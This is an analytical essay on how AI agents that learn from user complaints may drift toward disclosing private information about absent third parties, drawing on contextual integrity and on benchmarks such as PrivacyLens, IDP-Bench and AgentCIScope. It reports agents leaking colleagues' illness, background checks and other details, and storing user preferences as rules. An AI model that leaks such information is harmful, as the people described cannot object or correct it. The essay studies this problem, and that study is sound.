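# Absent third parties when AI agents adapt their privacy behavior to feedback

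## Agents that learn from complaints and the people who cannot complain

An AI agent is a system in which a language model acts for someone through tools such as email, calendars, files and web browsers. The model repeatedly picks a step, takes it and reads the result until it finishes the task. The user is the person who gives the agent its tasks, and the operator is the business or person that configures the agent and offers it to users. Both are principals, meaning the agent ought to follow their instructions.

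Much of what such an agent reads concerns other people. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, describe personal assistants that read a user's files, mail and calendar, keep memory between sessions, and often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. They add that users see less of the work as agents become more autonomous, because the agent chooses its own sources and retrieves more than it returns. The colleagues, relatives and former partners who appear in those sources did not choose the agent, and many do not know it exists.

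Agents also change in response to feedback. If a user tells an agent that it is too secretive, the agent shares more the next time. The people whose information it then shares had no part in that exchange. Researchers in computer science, ethics and data-protection law have recently begun to study whether such changes leave these people worse off and, if so, what anyone owes them, but the work is scattered.

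### How a complaint changes an agent

Suppose Maria's project for a client is late. The client wants to know why, and Maria tells her assistant to answer. The assistant finds an email in which a colleague mentions that Daniel, who was doing the main part of the work, is ill. It could write that the schedule has slipped and give a new date. It could write that a member of the team is unexpectedly away. Or it could write that Daniel is ill and add whatever else the email contained.

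Any reply that draws on the email is an information flow, meaning that it passes information about a person, the data subject, from a sender to a recipient under some condition. Under contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, a flow is acceptable if it fits the norms of its social setting. A disclosure that breaks those norms is a leak, and withholding something that the task needed and the norms allowed is an omission. When the assistant's reply omits something, the client writes back annoyed and Maria tells the assistant to stop being evasive. After a leak, though, Maria may be satisfied with the reply, and Daniel may never find out what the client read.

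Maria's complaint can change the agent in several ways. Adaptation here means any lasting change in the agent's behavior that feedback causes, so it includes all of them.

The best-known way to adapt a model to feedback is to train it on ratings. People score or compare the model's answers, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this kind of training commonly reduces feedback to one aggregate or scalar objective, and that standard chat formats put all human input under a single "user" role. Maria's thumbs-down therefore enters the training data as a lower number, with no record of Daniel, who might have rated the same message the opposite way.

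An operator can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and can take those examples from the logs of past sessions. If the operator selects sessions in which the user accepted the result, a session in which the agent told the client about Daniel's illness and the client replied "thanks, understood" will count as a good example.

A stored correction requires no training. The assistant writes a note to its own memory, such as "give clients the real reason for delays", and loads it in later sessions. The note takes effect at once and applies to anyone whose bad news later delays a project, not just Daniel. Operators can make similar changes through the standing instructions they write for an agent. An operator who receives fifty complaints about vague status updates can add an instruction to give specifics, which changes the agent's behavior for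 every user of the product.

Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, show how much of an agent's conduct depends on settings like these. They inspected the code of twelve open-source personal agent projects and interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. Memory, prompts and code determined what an agent recorded and when it acted, and hardly any of this was visible in conversation. Some companion systems recorded a user's refusal as just another entry in the history of the relationship. Whether a limit held depended on whether it was enforced in code or only written into a prompt, and interviewees typically added enforced limits after something had gone wrong. The study covers companions, mostly romantic ones, and the code was read but not run, so it is no evidence about what office assistants disclose. It does illustrate that the person who adds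 a limit is the one who saw something go wrong, and in Maria's case what she sees is the evasive email.

These routes differ in how easily anyone can undo them. A person with access can read and delete a stored note or instruction, but a change that training has spread across a model's parameters is far harder to find. Daniel cannot read the note or retrain the model. Repeated adaptation of either kind may produce drift, in which the agent gradually comes to favor its principals' convenience over the appropriate treatment of everyone else.

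### Who is absent

To correct the agent, Daniel would have to know that the flow had happened, have a channel through which to object, and have enough standing with whoever adapts the agent for his objection to count. Lacking any one of these is enough to stop a complaint, and in the plain version of the story Daniel lacks all three. An absent third party is a person whose information the agent handles, who is not a principal, and who has no working way to give the agent feedback because they lack knowledge, a channel or standing.

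Daniel's role is easy to confuse with those of several other people. A co-user shares the assistant, like a spouse on the same account or a teammate in the same workspace. Co-users may seriously harm each other's privacy, but they can type a complaint to the assistant. A recipient, here the client, sees the message and can reply, often to the inbox that the agent reads. The recipient's wishes may even conflict with Daniel's, since clients generally like explanations.

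A bystander recorded by a microphone is in a position closer to Daniel's. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) defines bystanders as people within a device's capture range whose data it records although they have no contract with the vendor. Because they are present, bystanders have at least a chance of noticing the device. The paper describes a 2021 British case, *Fairhurst v. Woodard*, in which a court sided with Mary Fairhurst, who complained that her neighbor's Ring cameras captured images and sound from her property. She knew about the cameras and could take the matter to a judge. Daniel was never within range of a device, and the agent got its information about him from something a colleague wrote, as the colleague had every right to do. But many bystanders never learn that they were recorded, and once a transcript of their conversation is in an agent's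 memory, their position is much the same as his.

The term "third party" needs care because many papers use it for someone other than the absent person discussed here. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, by Flemings, Yi and colleagues, uses it for the recipient of the data, such as a restaurant that asks the agent for a diner's phone number. Liu and colleagues use it for the contractors, analytics firms and police forces that obtain footage from a vendor. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a third party as someone other than the data subject, the organizations that control or process the data, and the people working under their authority. Daniel is the data subject, so he is not a third party under the GDPR, but the client may be one. Chen and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using "non-user" for anyone who becomes involved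 without operating the assistant.

Under this definition, a person is absent with respect to a particular flow of information, and the same person can be well represented in another. Suppose Maria asks the assistant to summarize a government minister's voting record. The minister does not know about the request and is nobody's principal, but she can still complain. If agents start to spread falsehoods about her, her office can call the operator or a newspaper, and the operator will probably listen because she is well known. The summary is not a leak either, since the record is public. Now suppose that a friend's email to Maria mentions the minister's cancer treatment, and the assistant repeats it to a client. The minister is then in the same position as Daniel.

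A harder case is a user who accuses a man of abuse and asks the agent to go through his old messages and draft a statement for a court. The definition includes him because he does not know about the request, cannot object and has no standing. Notifying him would be the wrong remedy, since it could put the user in danger. The definition covers people whose objections will not reach the agent, but it does not settle how much those objections should weigh. His wish to keep the messages secret weighs little here. His interest in the statement being accurate weighs more, and a court will let him contest it. If the agent sends the same accusation to his employer, he may get no hearing.

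Maria's brother enters a clinic appointment in the shared family calendar, knowing that Maria can see it. If her assistant mentions the appointment to their mother, he will probably find out and complain to Maria, but his complaint affects the assistant only if Maria turns it into an instruction. If the assistant tells a client that the appointment is why Maria is busy on Thursday, he is unlikely to hear of it. If he uses the same assistant himself, he is a co-user, and the agent can learn from his feedback directly.

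### Interdependent privacy

Other people's choices determine how much privacy Maria's brother and Daniel have. Biczók and Chia (2013) named this condition in *Interdependent Privacy*. They drew their early evidence from Facebook's permission system for social apps and built a game-theoretic model of the choices involved. A person who installed an app could hand over friends' birthdays, photos and locations along with her own details, and the friends typically had little opportunity to refuse. The Cambridge Analytica affair later made the pattern famous. The firm collected data on people who had agreed to take a survey and on their friends, who had not agreed to anything.

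*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources of the problem, following earlier work by Humbert and colleagues. Some data are inherently about several people, such as a group photo, a contact list or a shared calendar entry. Other data are about one person but support inferences about others, because relatives share genes and friends tend to resemble each other. An agent with access to a mailbox encounters both kinds. The email about Daniel is the first kind, because it is part of Maria's correspondence but describes him.

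To test whether language models notice the extra people, Hussain and colleagues wrote 97 short scenarios with a model's help. Each had a sender, a recipient, a main data subject and at least one "secondary subject", someone whom the same data expose and who may not have consented or even know. Of the eight open models tested, six recognized more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people. Seven scored below 74% on naming the secondary subjects, and five scored below 77% on whether sharing would be appropriate. The right answer on joint ownership was always yes and the right answer on appropriateness was always no, so a model that habitually agreed or refused could score well on one of these questions without understanding the scenario. The models also date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the agents now on sale. Unlike earlier benchmarks, this one clearly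 separates recognizing that a document concerns several people from keeping track of who they are, and a model may do the first but fail at the second.

Economists describe interdependent privacy as an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and that the parties therefore have no reason of their own to consider. In *Privacy self-management and the issue of privacy externalities*, de Brouwer (2020) argues that customers give up other people's data as well as their own in exchange for an online service. De Brouwer concludes that managing one's own privacy is impossible, however carefully one reads the settings.

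*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a market in which users share data with platforms, and each user's data reveal something about others. Once others have leaked a person's information, she has less reason to protect the rest, so the price a platform must pay for it falls, and people share too much. Competition between platforms does not fix this and may make it worse. Daniel's situation is similar, though no one is buying his data. If his colleagues' assistants have already told several outsiders that he is ill, he gains very little by being discreet himself. The competition result also gives reason to doubt that rival agent makers, each trying to please its own users, would protect him without outside pressure, although the model is about data prices and does not establish this.

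The externality can help or harm the third party. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, models a firm that passes information about one customer to a second seller, which then revises its beliefs about every similar customer. In Sun's worked example, the second seller is an insurer, and a customer values a policy at either 3 or 1. The insurer does best to charge 3 when it puts the chance of a high valuation above one third, and 1 otherwise. If it would have put a woman's chance just below one third, news about someone like her could push its estimate above one third and triple her price, even though she had no dealings with the firm that shared the news. A customer who starts just above one third may instead get a discount because the news lowers the insurer's estimate. According to Sun, the externality went in only one direction in earlier models of data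 collection. Sun's result requires the second seller to have market power, because under perfect competition prices do not respond to such beliefs and the externality disappears.

Sun's mechanism works through inference, whereas the email names Daniel outright, but in both cases disclosure can help or harm an absent third party. Daniel might want the client to know he is ill, because the client could otherwise think he missed a deadline through carelessness. A message that says only "Daniel has not delivered his part" keeps his illness private but damages his reputation. Someone speaking for absent third parties therefore cannot assume they always want silence, and nobody in the exchange has asked them. Sun finds that giving each affected customer a right of consent works better than banning disclosure or leaving it unregulated, but people can use that right only if they know beforehand that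 the information will be shared.

### Learning privacy from one person's decisions

An agent can leave third parties out of its learning even when its designers are careful. ARIEL, a well-made system that Flemings and colleagues built, is a clear example. It is meant to spare users repeated permission requests by inferring from their past decisions how they would answer a new one.

ARIEL stores each past decision as a request with a verdict, appropriate or inappropriate. A request has five parts, taken from contextual integrity: the type of data, the data subject, the sender, the recipient, and the condition or purpose of the transfer. Before any new request arrives, a language model sorts the possible values of these parts into ranked levels, for instance from the least to the most sensitive kinds of data. For each new request R, ARIEL gathers the past requests that differ from it in at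 most one part and compares the levels. Write R′ ≤ R when no part of a past request R′ ranks above the corresponding part of R. A past refusal applies to the new request if R′ ≤ R, and a past approval applies if R ≤ R′. For example, a user who let a bank have her full Social Security number has in effect agreed to give the same bank part of it for the same purpose. If several past decisions apply, ARIEL follows the majority. If none applies or the votes tie, the agent asks the user.

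Flemings and colleagues tested this on existing surveys of 500 people about smart-home assistants and 302 about student records. For each respondent, they used 60 answers as history and held back 10 to predict. They counted a prediction as right if it matched the respondent's answer. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of the system's approvals that were right with the share of respondents' approvals that it found. Compared with giving a language model the same history in its prompt, ARIEL reduced the gap to a perfect score on "appropriate" verdicts by up to 40.6%.

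In ARIEL's formal definition of a request, the data subject is always the user, so the ranked levels cover only the other four parts. This simplification is sensible for a tool that protects a person's own data, but it fits the data less well. One sample request has email content as the data type, the user as the data subject and the user's partner as the recipient, although most email is partly about, and partly written by, other people. In a sample ranking that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced for one user, the fourth of six levels is "Contact information and social connections", which treats other people as an attribute of the user.

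Suppose a developer connected such a system to Maria's whole mailbox. Maria once allowed the assistant to tell this client that she was off sick, and now the assistant has to decide whether to tell the client that Daniel is ill. Because the subject is fixed as "user", the new request matches the old one exactly, and the system applies Maria's earlier approval. The safeguard of asking when in doubt would not help, because the system would treat the match as certain. The developer could fix this by letting the data subject vary. The agent would then find no precedent for Daniel, but it would ask Maria, not Daniel. After a few such questions it would have a history for Daniel too, made up entirely of Maria's decisions.

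Maria may be a good judge of what Daniel would want kept private. She knows him, she knows what people in her office consider private, and people keep each other's secrets every day without a formal procedure. An agent that followed her considered view of what Daniel would want would do better than many. But researchers at Penn State found that people are much more concerned about sharing their own information with app developers than about revealing their friends' data. They studied apps, and people may be more tactful about a colleague's illness than about a friend's birthday. Still, the finding is evidence against treating a user's past choices as a fair sample of what her friends would have chosen.

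### How far research has noticed them

Chen and colleagues provide the fullest survey of assistants that were designed for one person but end up involving others, covering research up to September 2026. They screened 3,470 records and kept 58 studies, 38 of them from 2026. From these they extracted 118 "risk instances", each a traceable case in which a single-user assistant involved another person and a risk followed. The studies supported 94 of these with their own evidence, such as experiments or interviews, and the other 24 with argument.

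Chen and colleagues made 123 role assignments because some cases involved more than one kind of person. In 100 of these, the additional person was directly involved, mostly as a co-user or collaborator (56) or as someone communicating with the user through the assistant (41). Only 23 were indirect. In 15 of those, the person was picked up by sensors or exposed to what the assistant said or did. The remaining 8 were people like Daniel, who were involved only because information about them was in someone else's emails, documents or calendars.

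Chen and colleagues warn that their counts, including the 8 in 123, do not estimate how common or severe the risks are in real use. The counts reflect what researchers chose to study, and one study could contribute several related instances. The search could also easily have missed papers written in the vocabulary of privacy research, because its terms included "bystander", "non-user" and "without consent" but not "data subject" or "interdependent privacy". A single mailbox contains many people's names, which suggests that the true proportion is far higher, though no one appears to have measured it.

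The remedies in the review follow the same pattern. Researchers had implemented or tested a response to 32 of the 118 risk instances and only proposed one for 70, while 16 had no recorded response. The implemented responses meant to give affected people notice, consent or control all deal with cameras and microphones. The software crops a headset's video frames before they are uploaded to a cloud model, or filters out bystanders' voices. In the headset system, it is the user who confirms the upload.

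## Contextual integrity as a test of what may be passed on

Maria and the client may both be happy with a message that tells the client Daniel is ill, so calling it a leak requires a standard that comes from neither of them. Many researchers who study what language models disclose use a standard that Helen Nissenbaum developed for public surveillance. Street cameras and shopper cards record things that people already do in front of others, and older theories of privacy had trouble explaining what was wrong with that. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that public surveillance can violate a right to privacy because it takes information out of the setting in which people revealed it and ignores that setting's norms. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice", the idea that society consists of distinct areas of life with their own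 rules about who should get what.

### The parts of an information flow

Contexts, in Nissenbaum's sense, are areas of social life such as health care, education, family and work. Each has its own roles, activities, purposes, and norms about who may learn what. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes an informational norm by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. A flow that fits the norms of its context respects privacy, however much it reveals. For instance, citizens expect to know how their representatives vote, and representatives lose no privacy when citizens find out.

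The transmission principle, the condition under which information passes from sender to recipient, is the least familiar of the five. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, compares it to a sluicegate and gives the example of a mortgage application. The applicant is the subject, a credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, and the information is the contents of a credit report. The transmission principle is that the applicant has signed a waiver. Other information passes in confidence, because the recipient needs it, or because a law compels the sender to hand it over. Since consent is only one possible condition, Nissenbaum thinks that people who define privacy as control over one's own information mistake part of it for the whole.

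Daniel's case contains two flows of information. In the first, a colleague told Maria that Daniel was ill. The sender was a teammate, the recipient was the person running the project, and the unspoken condition was that she needed the news to plan the work. Few offices would object to that. In the second, Maria's assistant passes the same fact to a client, which is a leak by the norms of most offices. The recipient is outside the firm, and the condition is no longer met, since a client can plan around a new delivery date without knowing why anyone is away.

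Changing one detail of the case can change whether the message is appropriate. If the assistant writes to Daniel's manager instead of the client, the message is probably fine, because managers arrange cover and usually have to know who is off sick, though a diagnosis might still be too much. If the client remains the recipient but Daniel is on holiday, the assistant can most likely mention it. People tell strangers as much in automatic replies, and leaving it out could even be a mistake if the client needs to know when Daniel will be back. If Daniel had written "please tell them I'm ill, I don't want them to think I forgot", the transmission principle would be his own consent, and the original message would be appropriate as written. A message from the firm's personnel department would be worse than one from Maria, because that department holds sickness records in confidence. If Maria is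 the one who is sick, she can have the assistant tell the client simply because she wants to.

An agent can't decide these cases from a single parameter. A list of sensitive topics would lead it to wrongly block the message to the manager, while a list of trusted recipients would let it tell a trusted client everything. Nissenbaum (2019) reports two large survey experiments, run with Kirsten Martin, in which people's judgments depended on all five parameters. When a description left some of them out, people could read it in different ways.

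### Judging a new practice

Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, turns the theory into a nine-step procedure for judging a new practice, which reading notes on the Internet2 site reproduce. Kumar (2024) divides the procedure into five descriptive steps and four evaluative ones. An evaluator first describes the flows, the context, the people involved and the transmission principles, then compares them with the entrenched norms, meaning those that people in that context already live by. A departure from these norms is a prima facie violation, which is a violation unless someone can justify it. The evaluator then looks for harms and for effects on freedom, power and fairness, considers whether the practice serves or damages the purposes of the context, and recommends for or against the practice. Under the guide to the procedure in privaci.info's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*,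 a flow needs evaluation only if it breaches existing norms or if no existing norm covers it.

Suppose an operator wants its assistants to give clients the full reason for every delay. Under this procedure, the operator has to justify the change. It can argue that clients like explanations and users like contented clients. Daniel's interest in keeping his illness private weighs against the change, although he also has an interest in not looking careless. Fairness weighs against it too, because users and clients would benefit while the people who fall ill would lose privacy.

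The purposes of the context also matter, and weighing interests would miss them. Nissenbaum gives the example of medical confidentiality. Patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or stay away, which damages their health and sometimes other people's, so confidentiality serves health care as well as the patient. Something similar probably holds in Maria's office. Colleagues tell her early that someone is ill because they expect the news to stay in the team. If it starts to reach clients, her colleagues will tell her less or tell her later, and she will discover delays too late to do anything about them. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI assistants. But if this is right, the instruction that pleases one client makes Maria's next project harder to run, and that client's complaints would not reveal the problem.

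### Norms and preferences

On this account, neither Maria's approval nor the client's makes the flow appropriate. Even Daniel's wishes can be overridden. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors should report certain diseases to public health officials against a patient's will, because stopping contagion is one of the purposes of health care. Nissenbaum (2007) complains that philosophical theories often fail to resolve real conflicts, leaving the stakeholders to settle them in "a free-for-all of preferences". An agent that adapts to complaints is in a worse position, because it leaves out Daniel's preferences entirely.

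There is a serious case for preferences, though, because norms describe what people in a setting generally expect, and people differ. The privacy researcher Alan Westin sorted them into fundamentalists, who want as little disclosed as possible, pragmatists, who accept disclosure for a good reason, and the unconcerned. An assistant that applied one general norm to all of them would frustrate some and disclose too much about others. Nissenbaum (2015) also concedes that explicit norms probably cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life. A dinner party, for example, has hardly any rules about what people may say, whereas a courtroom has rules for nearly all of it. Where no norm applies, a person's own past choices may be the best guide available. Systems like ARIEL apply this idea by predicting a user's permissions from her earlier ones.

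The case for adapting to a user's feedback is strong when the information is about that user, and it is compatible with contextual integrity. For much of what people reveal about themselves, the transmission principle is their consent, so an agent that learns when someone consents is learning the norm.

The case for following a user's preferences is much weaker when the information is about Daniel. Following them makes sense when the user knows what she wants and suffers the consequences of a mistake. But if the assistant tells the client too much about Daniel, little of the harm falls on Maria, and she can only guess at his wishes. People do differ in what they want kept private, but here that is a reason to find out what Daniel prefers. He may be open about his health, in which case the general norm is too strict for him. An agent that personalizes to Maria will not discover this, and will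 apply her preferences to him and everyone else in her mailbox.

Her feedback can still be evidence about the norm. If she tells the assistant, "We always say who's out, this client has worked with the whole team for ten years", she is describing the context, which she knows better than the assistant does. If she says, "Stop being evasive, they're annoyed", she is expressing a preference. An assistant that stores the note "give clients the real reason for delays" in both cases has recorded a preference as a norm. To tell the two apart, it would need to ask a further question, such as whether Daniel would be surprised to see the email.

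### Norms that are missing, disputed or unjust

*Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (Prégent, 2025) collects earlier criticisms of contextual integrity and adds several new ones. One concerns practices so new that they have no norms yet. In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum judged the logging of web searches by comparing it with library borrowing, and argued that search companies should keep users' records in strict confidence because librarians do. Prégent objects that a norm has authority because it developed in a particular context to serve that context's purposes, and that it loses this authority when applied elsewhere. The result also depends on which comparison is chosen, since newspapers and broadcasters are public sources of knowledge too, and their norm is open access.

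This could happen with agents. One evaluator might compare an assistant that reads a whole mailbox to a private secretary, who sees everything and repeats very little. Another might compare it to a shared customer database, built so that anyone dealing with a client can see the whole file.

The objection matters little for the email about Daniel, however, because Prégent does not object to comparisons within a single context. She gives a similar example. If virtual assistants begin to help doctors, an evaluator can judge them by the norms that already applied in health care. Likewise, an email to a client is still a business email when an assistant writes it, and firms already had norms about what to tell clients about their staff. Her objection applies more strongly to practices that are new to the office, such as keeping a searchable memory of everything colleagues wrote about Daniel and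 drawing on it in unrelated tasks.

Nissenbaum (2019) agrees that many new practices have no reasonable precursor. She argues that the evaluator can still map the flow by its five parameters and then go straight to interests, values and purposes. This keeps the theory usable, but the verdict depends much more on who is judging, because two evaluators have no existing norms to look up and compare.

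Prégent thinks it depends on that anyway. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American libraries were subject to both their profession's rule of confidentiality and the USA PATRIOT Act, which allowed the government to obtain borrowing records. An evaluator has to say which of these norms should prevail. Following the sociologist James Rule, Prégent doubts that reasonable observers would agree on this, or on the purposes of a context. Nissenbaum takes the purpose of American health care to be relieving suffering and curing disease. Prégent suggests that someone who looked at how the system actually runs could argue that its dominant values are commercial ones such as speed and efficiency. An operator could similarly argue that the purpose of a consultancy like Maria's is to satisfy clients, which would favor telling the client about Daniel.

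This is a weakness in close cases, which the theory will not settle, but it matters less in clear ones. People who disagree about libraries and terrorism can still agree that a client should not read about a colleague's chemotherapy, and a test that reliably caught such disclosures would be useful.

The first worry behind the charge of conservatism is that a theory built on existing norms will block good changes. Nissenbaum grants in her book that, without the evaluative steps she later adds, the framework is "inherently conservative", since it flags any departure from entrenched practice. She replies that entrenched norms are only presumed to be better. A new practice can overcome that presumption if it does better for the people affected, better supports moral and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and better serves the ends of the context. She presumes in favor of existing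 norms because they usually represent a compromise among many interests. She expects critical theorists to call that naive, arguing that practices become entrenched because they suit the powerful, and she hopes that careful evaluation will expose such cases.

The second worry is that bad established practices will pass, and here the reply is less convincing. In an office where managers routinely mention colleagues' pregnancies to clients before deciding who will work on a project, an assistant that did the same would conform to local practice, and under the procedure conformity ends the analysis. Prégent argues that a practice nobody flags never reaches the moral steps. She also cites the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who worries that the theory's conservatism is a problem where technology reinforces old injustices. Nissenbaum could answer, correctly, that her 2019 definition counts only *legitimate*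 norms. But then somebody has to check whether the norm is legitimate before relying on conformity to it, and nothing in the nine steps prompts anyone to do so when the flow looks normal.

Agents that learn make this test harder to apply, because they can change what is normal. Prégent reports the legal scholar Lisa Austin's argument that once a society is used to public surveillance, a theory based on social norms cannot explain what is wrong with it. Suppose assistants in thousands of offices learn to name whoever caused a delay. Clients will come to expect a name, and a vague answer will begin to look like concealment. The presumption in favor of existing norms protects Daniel in the first year, but by the fifth it may protect the practice of naming him. Prégent concludes that when a technology overturns a context's norms, the theory can be used to judge it only in retrospect. Writing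 down the norms before the agent starts adapting, and judging later behavior by that record, would partly solve this problem for drift. The record will become outdated, and some of the changes will be improvements, but someone would have to argue for them.

### From a theory to tests for agents

Computer scientists like contextual integrity partly because its five parameters can serve as fields to fill in. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a module that fills in these fields inside a working agent. A language model lists each information flow in what the agent is about to send, with its sender, recipient, subject, type and transmission principle. It then marks each flow "allow" or "withhold" and gives a reason.

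PrivacyLens, a benchmark that Yijia Shao and colleagues published in 2024, is based on the same five fields. Each of its 493 scenarios starts as a list of parameters, is expanded into a short story, and ends as the record of an agent partway through a task. Researchers can therefore ask a model whether a flow would be acceptable and also see what it does when it has to write a message. According to Hussain and colleagues' summary of the results, leading models of the time leaked private information in more than a quarter of interactions, and their answers to the questions did not reliably predict their actions. An agent that acts on people's mail should therefore be judged by its actions.

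Even those figures may be too low. Microsoft rebuilt PrivacyLens so that agents worked with live tools such as Gmail and Notion, and tested OpenAI's o3 with a general instruction to be discreet. With live tools, o3's leak rate rose from 17.4% to 24.3% on two-tool tasks and from 22.6% to 28.6% on three-tool tasks. Adding PrivacyChecker lowered the live rates to 6.7% and 16.7%.

CIMemories, by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), covers persistent memory, where a correction like Maria's would be stored. The researchers gave models invented user profiles and tasks that called for only some of the contents, and the models frequently disclosed sensitive details that the tasks did not call for. Because the profiles describe the users themselves, the benchmark can show whether an assistant with a long memory would embarrass Maria, but it was not designed to show how the assistant would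 affect Daniel.

IDP-Bench, from June 2026, covers third parties. Hussain and colleagues had a language model rewrite PrivacyLens scenarios so that the data always concerned several people. They added fields for these secondary subjects and for the reason the data implicate them, such as co-ownership, family ties or having been in the same place. Each story has seven sentences, and the last one states what would be revealed about the secondary subjects. The models under test saw only the first six sentences and a vague instruction to share something.

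As a group, the models recognized co-owned data far more reliably than they named the secondary subjects. The two largest Qwen models judged the sharing inappropriate 91% to 96% of the time but named the secondary subjects correctly in only 61% to 73% of cases, so they often reached the right verdict without working out whom it protected. They may have understood enough of the situation to see that something was wrong. But "do not share" is always the correct verdict in IDP-Bench, so a general tendency to reject sharing would produce the same result. These older models also only answered questions and took no actions, so the results don't show how current agents would behave.

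*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows how much a one-sided test can hide. Its scenarios come in pairs built around the same image, which a person could appropriately send in one story but not in the other. GPT-4o approved about 70% of the appropriate flows and, by the paper's precision and recall figures, only about 2% of the inappropriate ones. The open model InternVL3.5-14B approved 95% and about 16%. A test with only inappropriate flows would rank GPT-4o well ahead and would not show that it rejected about three in ten of the images it should have shared. Those omissions are what users complain about. Evaluators need both halves of each pair to tell whether feedback has improved an agent or just made it more willing to share.

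AgentCIScope, an October 2026 benchmark by Guo, Chen and colleagues, gives agents 936 tasks across eleven applications, including email, calendars and documents. The benchmark labels each protected item with its subject and the people who should not receive it, and labels each person in a scenario by whether the agent acts for them. In one task, a recruiter asks her agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, finds the candidate's background check among the files and includes it in the message. The candidate, like Daniel, is an absent third party. Researchers could use these labels to compare leaks about users with leaks about everyone else on the same tasks, although the headline results group leaks by type of information, application and policy.

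The agents did poorly. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the instructions deliberately created opportunities to include too much, for example by asking for a briefing that would stand on its own. The differences between types of information are more informative. Agents leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time. They seem to protect information that looks sensitive in any setting but neglect information that is private only in some settings, where a theory of context should make the most difference.

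Guo and colleagues also removed disagreement about norms from their test. They had a language model judge each candidate item three times as a privacy fundamentalist, three times as a pragmatist and three times as someone unconcerned about privacy, and kept the item only if all three personas found the disclosure inappropriate. An operator therefore cannot easily dismiss the leaks as a difference of taste. But the test omits cases in which Maria and Daniel might reasonably disagree, and cases in which an agent would most need to know whose preferences it was following.

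Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu have criticized machine-learning research for applying contextual integrity loosely, and their criticism applies to parts of these benchmarks. Nissenbaum argues that attempts to reduce privacy to a class of "sensitive" information are bound to fail, but AgentCIScope draws its protected items from a fixed list of 39 types, though it also specifies subjects and recipients. She also holds that people who know a context from the inside, such as teachers or doctors, are the best judges of its norms. In IDP-Bench, however, the model Qwen2.5-72B wrote and screened the scenarios, took the test and was one of two graders. Hussain and colleagues reviewed a sample by hand and repeated part of the study with a different model as the writer, which helps, but they acknowledge that this does not replace larger-scale human validation. They also asked each question in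 five versions, citing Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's finding that results can change with the wording of a prompt.

Nissenbaum allows designers to fix a parameter when the setting guarantees its value, as in a hospital system where the subject is nearly always the patient. ARIEL's assumption that the subject is always the user fails for a mailbox, where the setting doesn't guarantee it. A more serious gap is that IDP-Bench tests nothing beyond the model's verdict. It never requires the model to weigh the interests of the people affected or the purposes of the context, which an agent would have to do when a user's complaint gives it a reason to depart from the norm.

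## How one-sided complaints push an agent toward sharing

Maria's complaint about one evasive email matters little by itself. But hundreds of complaints like it, each fair from the user's point of view, could lead the agent to tell outsiders much more about people like Daniel than it once did.

### What counts as drift

An agent has drifted if four things are true. Feedback from its principals has caused a lasting change in its behavior. On comparable tasks, it now leaks more about absent third parties than before, judged by norms written before the change. The extra disclosure makes things easier for users or operators. And nobody responsible for the agent decided that it should handle these people's information more freely. An agent can wrong absent people in other ways, for instance by letting a client think that Daniel forgot a deadline, but one-sided complaints most directly encourage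 leaks.

Learning what a user wants done with her own information is not drift, even when her wishes conflict or change. Flemings and colleagues found contradictions within individual users' past decisions and note that people may become more cautious about their data as they age. ARIEL cannot detect such a change by itself, so they suggest that it occasionally send a decision back to the user for confirmation.

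Judging an agent only by the user's wishes becomes a problem when the information is about other people. In *CIDER* (2026), a dataset of individual people's disclosure boundaries, the right answer is whatever the user preferred. Its analysis counts "norm-based override" as an error, meaning that a model follows contextual norms or ethical duties, such as a profession's disclosure policy, even though the user was permissive about general or anonymized disclosures. This scoring is fair for a tool that manages the user's own data, but if the data concern a therapist's patient, the supposed error may be the correct answer. An agent trained on such scores could drift toward sharing while its measured accuracy improved.

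An agent may also leak more because it has become worse at judging privacy in general, perhaps after the operator switched to a cheaper model. It would then probably leak more about Maria too, and make more omissions. The open models that Hussain and colleagues tested often failed to name everyone a document concerned, though no user complaints had caused this. Hussain and colleagues also describe a framework by Kamleitner and Mitchell, in which protecting other people's data requires realizing that the data are moving, recognizing that others have a stake in them, and respecting that stake. An agent that lacks skill typically fails at realizing or recognizing. A drifted agent may still answer correctly, when asked, that the email concerns Daniel's health, but tell the client anyway.

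An operator might also decide that clients should hear the full reason for every delay. That may be a bad decision, but someone made it and is responsible for it, whereas drift happens without anyone deciding. The distinction can be unclear, because an operator who sees that leaks about employees are rising and lets the process continue has made a choice, whatever caused the rise.

### From complaints to a habit

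The causal argument starts with who each mistake harms. If the assistant leaves out something Maria needed, she has to send a second email, and she can correct the assistant on the spot. A leak about Daniel harms him, and Maria may never look at the message again.

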